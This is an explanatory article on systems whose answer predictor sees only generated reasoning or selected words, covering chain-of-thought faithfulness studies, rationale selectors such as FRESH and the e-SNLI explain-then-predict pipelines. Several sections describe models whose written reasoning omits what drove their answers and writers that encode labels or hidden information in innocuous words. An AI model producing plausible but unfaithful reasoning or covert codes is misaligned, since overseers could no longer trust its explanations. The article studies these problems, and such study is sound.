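# Training answer predictors that see only the generated reasoning text

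## What it means for an answer to depend only on the reasoning text

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a rationale in older work on text classifiers. The model normally still has access to the question when it answers, but in a smaller body of work, one stage reads the question and writes the reasoning, and another computes the answer from that reasoning alone. In 2016 researchers built classifiers this way, which picked words out of a document and predicted its label from only those words. By 2026 researchers were imposing the same restriction on language models during reinforcement learning.

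Making an answer depend only on the reasoning text is attractive because people want to use the reasoning as an explanation. Someone who relies on a model to check a factual claim needs to know how the model reached its verdict, and the reasoning text looks like a record of that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls such a text plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. A text can be plausible without being faithful, and ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning does little to prevent this. The model computes each word of its answer from all the preceding text, including the question, so it can work out the answer from the question without using the reasoning.

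Two papers from 2023 showed that a model's written reasoning may not account for its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added hints at a particular answer to the prompts. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the text varied substantially from task to task, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). A model can follow its written steps closely and still omit something that influenced them, which is the failure Turpin's group found. Removing the question at the answering stage is a response to the problem Lanham's group tested for,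 that the answer may not depend on the text.

### How far current models rely on what they write

Measurements from 2026 of how much answers depend on the written reasoning vary, and much of the variation seems to come from whether the model needed the text. The cleanest test is a puzzle given to 25 models with downloadable weights in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026). Four letters sit in four boxes, a list of swaps moves them around, and the model writes down the full arrangement after every swap. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a different valid one and let the model continue. In the Qwen3 family, the final answer followed the altered step 16 to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97 to 100% of the time at 14 billion. When Xin asked for the answer with no written steps, every model that was competent at the puzzle scored at chance, one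 in 24, with four or more swaps. These models followed their steps because they had no other way to get the answer. With only two swaps, the largest Qwen3 model was right 58% of the time without writing anything.

On everyday tasks, results vary widely between models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, it changed after 88% of deletions for OpenAI's o4-mini, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A low rate does not necessarily mean that the answer is independent of the reasoning text. Kimi-K2.5 changed its answer after about 1% of deletions on the same kind of problem, yet it solved 96% of the problems with written reasoning and 2% without. It needed the text as a whole but rarely any single sentence, presumably because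 the neighbouring sentences supplied the missing information.

Part of a long chain of thought may also come after the answer has settled. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the text off after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. They kept only cases where the written reasoning had raised the model's confidence well above its level without reasoning. Confidence in the final answer tended to jump at one sentence, after 13 to 23% of the text in a Gemma 4 model and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. When they corrupted a fifth of the numbers before that sentence, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. The comparison is a little uneven, because in the early-corruption runs they also removed the rest of the text, so no later passage could repair the damage. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning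 Theater*, studied two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They could decode the final answer from the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, long before the text revealed it. This happened mainly on easy recall questions and much less on hard questions with several steps.

Editing the reasoning text probably overstates somewhat how much the answer relies on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared the editing test with a stricter one on chains of invented facts. In the stricter test, they left the text unchanged but replaced the activations at a stated step with those from a run in which that step had a different result. They then checked whether the answer switched to the one implied by the different result. For Qwen3-4B, it switched for 76.9% of steps, compared with 88.2% when they edited the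 text. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the switch rate in the stricter test fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

All of this depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that amount has risen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete when it isn't allowed to reason in text. The UK's AI Security Institute rates mathematics problems by how long they take people, and it put Astra's limit without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A 14-billion-parameter model that must write down its swaps is a poor guide to a model like Astra, which could skip the text on many problems where earlier models needed it.

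### Writer and reader

One way to stop a model from getting the answer straight from the question is to remove the question before the answer is computed. The writer sees the question and produces the reasoning text, and the reader computes the answer. The writer and reader may be separate models or a single one. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) uses one network for both jobs and deletes the question from the network's input before it answers. A reader is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the writer trains.

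Let $q$ stand for the question, which might be a sum, a product review or a pair of sentences to compare. Let $r$ be the reasoning text and $a$ the answer. The usual arrangement gives each combination of text and answer the probability

$$p(r, a \mid q) = p(r \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, r).$$

The writer produces $r$ given $q$, and then the reader produces $a$ given both. This formula assumes nothing. It is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any system that writes first and answers afterwards, including one whose reader ignores $r$ completely. Taking the question away from the reader changes it to

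$$p(r, a \mid q) = p(r \mid q)\; p(a \mid r).$$

The formula no longer includes the question, which makes it a real restriction. Once the text is fixed, the answer is independent of the question. If the writer were given a different question but produced the same text, the reader would assign the same probability to every possible answer. A design like this, in which the question affects the answer only by affecting which text the writer produces, is a text bottleneck.

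The related term "explain-then-predict" applies more loosely to any pipeline that generates an explanation from the question and then predicts the answer from the explanation. In practice, some of these pipelines also give the question to the answer predictor, and only those that don't can be bottlenecks.

An answer predictor that sees only the reasoning text can still use what it learned in training, such as arithmetic or general knowledge, even if the text contains none of it. The model that generates the text sees the whole question, so it can do some or all of the work before it produces its first word.

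### One sum, three texts

Suppose the question is 17 + 25 + 8 + 40 + 36, whose answer is 126. The examples below show three texts a writer might produce and what each kind of reader can do with them.

| Reasoning text | Reader without the question | Reader with the question |
|---|---|---|
| "17 and 25 make 42. Adding 8 gives 50, and adding 40 gives 90. Only 36 is left." | Adds 36 to 90 and answers 126 | Answers 126, from the text or from the question |
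| "The sum is 126." | Copies 126 | Copies 126, or adds up the numbers |
| "Add the numbers one at a time and keep a running total." | Has no numbers and must guess | Adds up the five numbers and answers 126 |

A reader's accuracy is evidence about whether it used the reasoning text only if it doesn't have the question, because a competent reader with the question gets 126 every time. If we change the 90 in the running totals to 100, a reader without the question answers 136, while one with the question can redo the sum and still answer 126.

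The running totals and the bare result are both sufficient, meaning that a reader can predict the answer from either one without seeing the question. The bare result is a case of answer leakage, where the text states the answer and a reader can copy it without following any steps. Leakage is hard to avoid in practice because most chains of thought end with the answer, so a reader needs only the last line, even when all the steps are present and correct.

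A subtler problem is label encoding, in which the choice of words signals the answer independently of what the words mean. If the question were whether the sum is even, a writer could work out the answer and then open with "First" for yes and "To begin" for no. A reader trained alongside it could learn this code and answer perfectly. One way to look for such codes is to give the text to a different model, which never learned the code, and see what it answers.

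Faithfulness is a separate property. The running totals are faithful if the writer reached 126 by adding the numbers in that order. If its network had already computed 126 from the question and then produced a derivation to match, the same text would be just as sufficient but not faithful, and a reader could not tell the two cases apart from the text alone.

### Training the writer on the reader's success

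Several of these systems train the writer according to how well the reader predicts the answer, usually measured as a log-probability. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the reader gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and then "6" a probability of 0.8, the answer 126 has a probability of 0.72. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The natural logarithms of 0.9 and 0.8 are about −0.11 and −0.22, for a total of −0.33. A perfect score is zero. A reader given the vague text might assign 126 a probability of only 0.01, which scores −4.6. A likelihood reward is based on the probability, or log-probability, that the reader assigns to the correct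 answer after seeing the text. Unlike a simple mark of right or wrong, it gives credit to a text that makes the correct answer more likely, even if the reader still favors another answer.

The difficulty is getting that score back to the writer. Neural networks normally learn by gradients: the training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the score, and then adjusts all the weights in the helpful direction. That calculation needs a smooth path from weights to score. Sampling a word breaks the path. The writer assigns smooth probabilities to "90" and "100", but the reader receives one or the other, and there is nothing halfway between them for a tiny change in the weights to produce. Reinforcement learning goes around the gap. The writer samples several texts for the same question, the reader scores each one, and training makes the texts that beat the average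 likelier and the rest less likely. If four texts score −0.3, −0.5, −4.6 and −4.2, the average is −2.4, and the first two gain probability at the expense of the others. This is a policy-gradient method, and it rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(r)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(r)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid q)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the writer's weights and $R(r)$ for the reader's score, on the assumption that the score does not itself depend on $\theta$. The right-hand side needs the score of each finished text and the gradient of the writer's own log-probability for it, and both are available. No gradient has to pass through the sampled words.

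Training like this can change the reasoning text a great deal. The Llama model that Viteri and colleagues used would list the numbers in a long sum and then give a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time, writing "calculate 6 + 89 = 95" and continuing from 95. But the reward depends only on how probable the text makes the right answer, so "The sum is 126" would score at least as well as any derivation. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough model could compute the answer and store it in the text, or hide the question there in encoded form, though they expect their training setup to discourage both.

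For any system built this way, does hiding the original question from the answer predictor make the stated steps the explanation of the answer, and how much accuracy does the system lose as a result?

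## Selecting words from the input and predicting from them alone

In the earliest of these systems, the writer was a selector, which could only pick words from the question, usually a document to classify. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted short extracts that could justify a classifier's output. They had documents and labels to train on, but no examples of good extracts.

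Their main data came from BeerAdvocate, a website where people review beers and rate the appearance, smell and palate separately. If a reviewer gives the appearance five stars, a good extract might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the reader should be able to predict the five stars from that phrase alone.

### Training the selector and the reader together

The selector is a recurrent network, a neural network that processes text one word at a time. It goes through the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. One random draw per word then produces a mask, a string of ones and zeros in which 1 marks a kept word. The draws are independent in the simpler version, while in the other each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to pick out whole phrases. The reader, a second recurrent network, receives only the kept words and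 predicts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

Let $x$ be the review, $y$ the true rating, $z$ the mask and $f_\phi(z, x)$ the reader's prediction from the kept words. The cost of a mask is

$$\text{cost}(z, x, y) = \lVert f_\phi(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the kept words, and the third counts how often the mask switches between keeping and dropping, so it penalizes scattered selections. For the beer extracts, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. In a six-word text, keeping words two to four adds $3\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 = 7\lambda_1$ to the prediction error, while keeping the first, third and fifth words adds $3\lambda_1 + 5\lambda_2 = 13\lambda_1$.

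Training looks for the selector weights $\theta$ and reader weights $\phi$ that minimize the expected cost over the training data $D$:

$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)} \big[\text{cost}(z, x, y)\big].$$

Computing that expectation exactly would require summing over every possible mask, and an average review of 145 words has about $4 \times 10^{43}$ of them. So Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks per review and used the policy gradient described earlier, which makes masks with high loss less likely. They trained the reader at the same time on the same sampled extracts.

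This worked well on the beer reviews. When the selector kept 14% of the text to predict appearance, 96% of the kept words came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. With 7% of the text kept, the figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Picking words by attention weights, which measure how much a network draws on each word, gave 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. The reader's error stayed close to that of a model with the full text. The test is fairly lenient, since any word in the right sentence counts as correct. Lei and colleagues also had to filter the training reviews, because people who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste too, which made the ratings hard to tell apart.

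Joint training is unstable for two reasons. First, a handful of samples from so many masks gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, so two runs that differ only in their random starting point can end up with very different results. Second, the two networks depend on each other while both are still poor. The reader learns only from what the selector picks, and the selector's only feedback is how well the reader predicts. If the early extracts are uninformative, the reader can fit their quirks, and its scores then push the selector towards similar extracts.

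### Training the stages one after another

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) removes the joint training. Its method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on full documents. It then scores each word by its importance to that classifier, using either attention weights or gradients, which measure how much a small change to the word would change the output. From each document, FRESH extracts either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken span with the highest total score. It then trains a new classifier, the reader, on the extracted text alone, and no gradient passes from the reader back to the selection.

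They compared FRESH with a full-text classifier and with Lei's joint training on five datasets. All the systems used BERT or one of its variants, which are language models pretrained on large amounts of text. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. A perfect score is 1. Each entry is the score of the method's best variant.

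| Dataset and task | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank: is a sentence positive? | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News: what is the topic of an article? | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference: what did a clinical trial find? | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies: is a film review positive? | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
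| MultiRC: is this answer about a passage correct? | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH scored one to nine points below a model that reads the full text, and it beat joint training on four of the five datasets. Its results also varied much less across random seeds. On the sentiment sentences, one version of joint training ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 over five seeds, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Jain and colleagues tried 20 settings of the joint method's two penalties, and in many runs the selector ended up keeping the whole document or none of it.

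The comparison probably favors FRESH slightly. Its result is the best of four variants, while the joint training result is the best of two. Jain and colleagues also forced the joint selector's extracts to the fixed length at test time, although its reader had not been trained on fixed-length extracts. In Evidence Inference and MultiRC, the reader receives the query along with the extract from the passage, and in MultiRC the query includes the candidate answer. The small losses on those two tasks are therefore weaker evidence of how a reader performs with only the extract.

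Jain and colleagues then replaced the predictor with three human annotators, who each labeled 100 extracts from Movies and 100 from MultiRC. Given FRESH's unbroken spans, they were right on 92% of the film reviews and 69% of the MultiRC items. They got 88% and 57% with spans from joint training, and 99% and 87% with passages that other people had marked as evidence. Even random spans gave 84% and 65%. Almost any third of a film review shows whether the writer liked the film, and the four-point gap between FRESH's spans and random ones on MultiRC could easily be chance with 100 items.

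### A code made of harmless words

A selector can encode a label just by choosing between two uninformative words. Suppose every review in a dataset contains both "the" and "a". The selector can infer the label from the whole review, then keep "the" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones.

| Review | Label | Word kept | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was a delight" | Positive | The | Positive |
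| "The waiter was a bore" | Negative | a | Negative |
| "A lovely room with the best view" | Positive | the | Positive |
| "A dull film from the first scene" | Negative | A | Negative |

Lei's penalties do not stop a jointly trained selector and reader from settling on this code. In the first review, keeping "The" incurs a penalty for one word and one switch, the same as keeping "delight". A code that keeps "the" for positive reviews and nothing for negative ones would incur an even lower penalty.

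A predictor can infer the label from the fact that the selector kept the word "the", even though "the" occurs in every review and its presence is therefore uninformative. *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) bases its definition of encoding on this extra predictive power, which comes from the selection rather than the selected values.

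Something close to this happens in practice. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a selected example, a beer review from which the selector kept only a hyphen and the predictor still correctly predicted "negative". The paper calls the general problem rationale shift, in which the selected words no longer reflect the document's meaning but the predictor remains accurate. Its remedy, DAR, adds a second predictor that is trained on full documents and then frozen. The selector must pick words from which both predictors can predict the label.

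Their experiment with BERT on beer appearance shows that accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the extracts. Ordinary joint training reached 92.1% accuracy, but its extracts scored only 20.5 out of 100 for overlap with the words people had marked. DAR was slightly less accurate, at 89.9%, but its overlap score was 72.8.

### What the pattern of selection can carry

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that encoding is the optimal solution to joint training under three conditions. The label must follow from the input without noise, there must be no more classes than input features, and each extra feature kept must increase the penalty. The optimal solution then keeps at most one feature per example. In the proof, the selector classifies the input itself and signals the class through its choice of feature. Lei's length penalty meets the third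 condition, so the beer extracts were probably good partly because training never reached the optimum. That would also fit the poor extracts from BERT, a more capable network that may be better at finding and reading such codes.

The clearest demonstration that a selector can convey the answer through its choice of inputs uses images of handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues took L2X, a 2018 method that trains a selector and a predictor together, and let the selector keep one pixel out of 784. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given the whole image. One pixel is either inked or blank, which isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, so the predictor must have used the pixel's position, which the selector had chosen after processing the whole image.

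To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. Each pixel has a 50% chance of being kept, whatever the digit, so the pattern of missing pixels carries no information about the digit and the evaluator must rely on pixel values. Its accuracy on the single pixels L2X selected was 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

They also showed that a joint selector can leave out something that affects the answer in every case. In their example, a patient has chest pain. If the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors should look at cardiac imaging, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can check the troponin level and then keep either the imaging or the X-ray. The predictor can infer how to judge the patient's risk from which one it receives, even though troponin never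 appears in the explanation.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extended this result to any feature that matters only through which side of a boundary it falls on. Say a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C, and the system puts a zero wherever the selector removes a value. The selector can remove the temperature on every warm day. The reader learns that zero means warm, so its predictions stay perfect and the selection is shorter. The explanation for a warm day then leaves out the temperature, even though it alone determined the sales. The paper proves that, under the usual training objective, a solution like this scores better than one that always selects the deciding feature. The proof holds for any number of classes and for numerical predictions.

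If the two sides of the boundary are equally likely, the selector can hide the feature half the time without losing accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues measured rates close to this on artificial data with a known answer. INVASE, another joint method, identified the deciding feature in about 51% of cases, and L2X did so in about 58%.

Their own method replaces a removed value with a random draw from the same feature's values elsewhere in the data. A missing temperature then looks like an ordinary temperature, so the reader can't easily tell it is missing. In the median run, this method found the deciding feature every time, with the selector and reader still training together. The theoretical guarantee holds only for replacements that fit the values left in place, whereas the method draws each replacement independently. Independent draws worked on tables of numbers, even strongly correlated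 ones, but I expect them to work less well on text, because a language model can easily spot a random word in the middle of a sentence.

### Does separate training remove the problem?

FRESH selects words without regard to how well the reader predicts from them, so training doesn't reward a private code and the two stages can't settle on one. This is an improvement when the selector and reader would otherwise drift towards using hyphens as a code. FRESH also keeps a fixed share of each document, so it can't signal the label by keeping more words for one class than for another.

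A code could still arise by accident, and the reader would learn it. The importance scores come from a classifier that has read the whole document and predicted its label, and Jain and colleagues do not require those scores to reflect what the classifier used. If its attention tended to land on a full stop in positive reviews and on a comma in negative ones, FRESH would select those punctuation marks and train its reader on them. Jethani and colleagues make the same objection to evaluators that retrain on selected features, since such an evaluator can learn whatever the selections encode. *Don't be fooled* (2023) repeats the warning.

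Separate training protects against this only if the reader never trains on the selector's output. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' selection method, trains its reader on randomly masked inputs and trains the selector to pick features that let this reader predict well. On the digits it reached 93.8% accuracy, about two points below L2X, and EVAL-X still reached 86.7% from its selections. Two radiologists who compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays ranked its selections first almost every time. However, the reader's task is harder because it must predict from any subset of the input.

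Even this does not establish that the selected words led to the verdict. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a selector that uses nothing from a classifier except its verdict on a film review. The selector keeps the words in the review that are most typical of that verdict across the training data. EVAL-X recovered the right label 83.7% of the time from ten words and 92.4% from 100, practically the same as the original classifier's 92.5%. The extracts contain real evidence about the review, so this is a milder fault than a code of hyphens. But the selector chose the words after the verdict was made, and would have chosen the same ones however the classifier had reached it.

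The standard scores for extracts can be misleading too. Movies, MultiRC and Evidence Inference belong to ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues built for comparing extracts on common data. One of its scores, comprehensiveness, measures how far a model's confidence falls when the extract is removed. If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive when given the full text and 40% confident without the extract, the score is 0.3. Another score, sufficiency, compares the model's confidence on the extract alone with its confidence on the full text. Hsia and colleagues added a component that recognizes whether an input is a whole document, an extract or a remainder, and adjusts the confidence to improve the scores. On Movies, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based extracts from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction or extract on the original documents. With the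 same component, randomly chosen words got a higher combined score than any unmodified method they tried.

So FRESH removes the incentive to encode the label, but the first classifier can still decide the label and pass on words that fit it. The human tests make a crude code unlikely on film reviews, because annotators who had never learned one still got 92% right. The tests can't rule out that the classifier chose words to fit its label, because those words would persuade a person just as well. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show why it selected a particular extract, and this limit applies to every writer in these systems.

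### Where the answer is already in the text

Selection works best when one part of the document is enough to determine the answer. In one MultiRC item, the question is how a mirror reflection differs from the actual image, and the proposed answer is that they are exactly the same. The passage contains the sentence "The image in a reflection is reversed", and a reader with the query and that sentence can reject the answer. Film reviews are easier still because reviewers state their opinion many times, and FRESH lost one point when it cut the reviews to about 220 words.

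Dropping words can help when most of a document is irrelevant. Lei and colleagues also tested their method on finding similar posts in AskUbuntu, a forum for technical questions. With about 12% of the words, their system scored 54.6 on a standard retrieval measure, compared with 53.0 for the full body. The titles alone scored 60.0, presumably because a title is already a short summary of the post.

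The largest loss in Jain's results came on the shortest texts. A fifth of a 17-word sentence is three or four words, and a sentence like "not nearly as funny as the first one" needs most of its words to keep its meaning.

Selection fails for a different reason when the answer depends on a step that the input does not contain. For the sum 17 + 25 + 8 + 40 + 36, a selector can keep the five numbers, but it can't include 90, the running total after the first four, because 90 is not in the input. The reader then has to do all the arithmetic itself, and the extract does not show how it did so. To show the reader an intermediate result, a writer must generate words that are not in the input.

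## Written explanations for sentence-pair inference: the e-SNLI pipelines

In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. Connecting the sentences to the right label usually takes everyday knowledge that neither sentence contains. For example, the premise that an adult dressed in black holds a stick contradicts the hypothesis that an adult is walking away empty-handed. A selector could keep "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", but it couldn't add that people hold sticks in their hands.

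Neutral pairs are harder for a selector. If the premise describes a woman standing behind a child on a swing, and the hypothesis describes a mother playing with her daughter, the label depends on something the premise leaves out. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of explanation datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) conclude that highlighted words cannot justify a neutral label in this task.

The standard dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs, with photo captions as premises and hypotheses written by crowd workers. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had another 6,325 workers explain the labels in their own words. Workers first highlighted the important words and then had to use at least half of them in the explanation. For the stick example, one worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

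Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that make sense without the sentence pair. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", which is useless to someone who hasn't seen the sentences. That instruction is a large part of why a reader can work from these explanations alone. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against requiring this of explanations in general, since a valid explanation can still depend on the original input.

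### Two orders for the same parts

Camburu and colleagues built two systems from nearly the same components. In both, a recurrent network processes each sentence in both directions and condenses it into 4,096 numbers. Call the results $u$ for the premise and $v$ for the hypothesis. The later stages work from

$$f = [\,u,\; v,\; |u - v|,\; u \odot v\,],$$

which places the two vectors next to their absolute difference and their entry-by-entry product, so that the later layers can compare the sentences directly.

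In the first design, predict-and-explain, a small classifier computes the label from $f$. A second recurrent network then generates the explanation word by word, also from $f$, with the predicted label as its first word. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}},$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.6. The explanation comes after the label and has no effect on it. Deleting the second network from the finished system would not change a single prediction.

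Explain-then-predict generates the explanation before the label. For the writer, Camburu and colleagues dropped the classifier and the label word and trained the network only to reproduce human explanations. A separate network, the reader, predicts the label from the explanation without seeing the sentence pair, so this design is a text bottleneck. They trained the two networks separately, so, as in FRESH, training does not reward the writer for using a private code. A second version of the writer adds attention over the words of the two sentences.

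| System | Test accuracy | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without explanations | 84.01% | none generated |
| Predict-and-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by a little over two points, but the explanations improved considerably. Camburu and colleagues see this as a reason to be more confident that when explain-then-predict gives a correct label, it does so for the right reasons.

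The last column supports that less strongly than it appears to. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test explanations by hand, with partial credit, and for predict-and-explain they counted only the 80 pairs that the system had labeled correctly. They also tuned predict-and-explain for label accuracy, but tuned the other two systems for how well they predicted human explanations. Adding attention improved the explanations by 14 points without changing what the reader received, so the order of the stages may account for little of the difference. The grades also measure only whether an explanation justifies the label, which is plausibility in the sense introduced earlier.

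A model that sees only the hypothesis of an SNLI pair can often predict the label, but it rarely writes a correct explanation. Many hypotheses give the label away because workers who needed a contradiction tended to write about nobody doing something, or somebody sleeping. On the first 100 test pairs, a hypothesis-only classifier labeled 66 correctly, while a hypothesis-only generator wrote about seven correct explanations. However, the label predictor in explain-then-predict cannot check an explanation against the pair, so it can give the right label even when the explanation is incorrect.

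### Reading the form of the sentence

When Camburu and colleagues gave the reader human explanations, it predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated about 97% with a different model. These results confirm that the explanations are sufficient to predict the label. The accuracy is also suspiciously high, because the facts in an explanation often don't determine the label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

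The reader can do so well because people phrase their explanations differently for each label. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) lists the common patterns. The right-hand column below fills in some of them with invented words.

| Label | Common forms | With invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "X is a type of Y", "X implies Y" | A blick is a type of dax |
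| Neutral | "Not all X are Y", "Just because X doesn't mean Y" | Not all blicks are daxes |
| Contradiction | "Cannot X and Y at the same time", "X is not Y" | You cannot blick and dax at the same time |

The label is easy to guess in all three rows, even though "blick" is a nonsense word. All but 2.6% of the explanations that the 2019 study generated for the test set matched at least one of its patterns or contained "not". That figure overstates the regularity somewhat, because the patterns include "X is Y", which fits many English sentences.

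The dataset's creators had already tried to remove stock phrases by replacing about 11% of the explanations, mostly ones that wrapped the whole premise and hypothesis in a formula like "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Shorter patterns survived, and both Camburu's group and Wiegreffe and Marasović reasonably regard them as natural to the task. "Not every patient is a man" explains why surgery on a patient doesn't entail surgery on a man, and "not every" is part of that explanation. Anyone who speaks English can understand these patterns, unlike the hyphen that stood for a negative beer review. But a reader can respond to "not every" and ignore the patient and the man, in which case a false or meaningless explanation in the right form works as well as a true one.

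In one of Camburu's examples, the premise is that three firefighters are coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside it. The explanation generator without attention wrote that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station", which is garbled, and then "doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire". The graders gave this explanation no credit, but the answer predictor correctly chose "neutral".

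Human explanations may also help a classifier partly because nobody told the workers to avoid hinting at the label. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) gave four pretrained classifiers an explanation along with each sentence pair. Human explanations raised accuracy by about 29 points on average. Explanations from GPT-4o mini, which was instructed not to reveal or hint at the label, raised it by 17 to 19 points. The classifiers had fewer than 700 training examples, which gave them little chance to learn the task from the pairs alone, so the gains would probably be much smaller with the full dataset.

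### The same designs with photographs

Xie and colleagues had built a visual version of SNLI by replacing each premise with the photo it originally described. For *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) relabelled the neutral pairs outside that dataset's training set, added explanations and trained both designs on the result. They averaged accuracy over the three labels. A model without explanations scored 72.52%, predict-and-explain 73% and explain-then-predict 69.40%, so the bottleneck lowered accuracy by about three points compared with using no explanations. The reader scored 90.55% on explanations from the dataset.

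The generated explanations were much worse than in the text-only task. Do and colleagues judged 20% of them relevant for predict-and-explain and 35% for explain-then-predict. If the reader was right 69% of the time and only 35% of the explanations were relevant, it must have labeled at least about a third of the pairs correctly after an irrelevant explanation. In one such case they describe, the writer produced an irrelevant sentence of the form "Just because … doesn't mean …" and the reader correctly answered "neutral".

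Poor training data is partly responsible. The training explanations were written about captions, not photos. When Do and colleagues checked 100 of these older explanations against the photos, only 57% of those with correct labels were relevant. About 31% of the neutral labels in the training set were wrong, because a photo often settles what its caption leaves open. The writer therefore learned the usual phrases from examples that often had little to do with the picture. This makes the relevance figures a poor guide to what a writer could achieve with good data, but it also shows that bad explanations reduce the reader's accuracy only a little.

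### Does the writer have to know the label first?

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that the writer in explain-then-predict must infer a new pair's label before it can generate a fitting explanation, because it has learned to produce the explanation of the correct label. The reader then needs only to recognize the form of the text. On this account, the explanation no more causes the decision than it does in predict-and-explain.

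The sentence forms make the argument quite persuasive. Once the writer has generated "Just because", the label will almost certainly be "neutral", even though the explanation hasn't yet mentioned anything from the pair. The accuracy figures also support the argument. If the reader is as reliable on generated explanations as on human ones, a total accuracy of 81.71% means that the writer expressed the right label about 84% of the time, almost exactly the ordinary classifier's score. The calculation is rough, but we would expect this result if the writer classified the pair much as the ordinary model does and the reader added a few errors.

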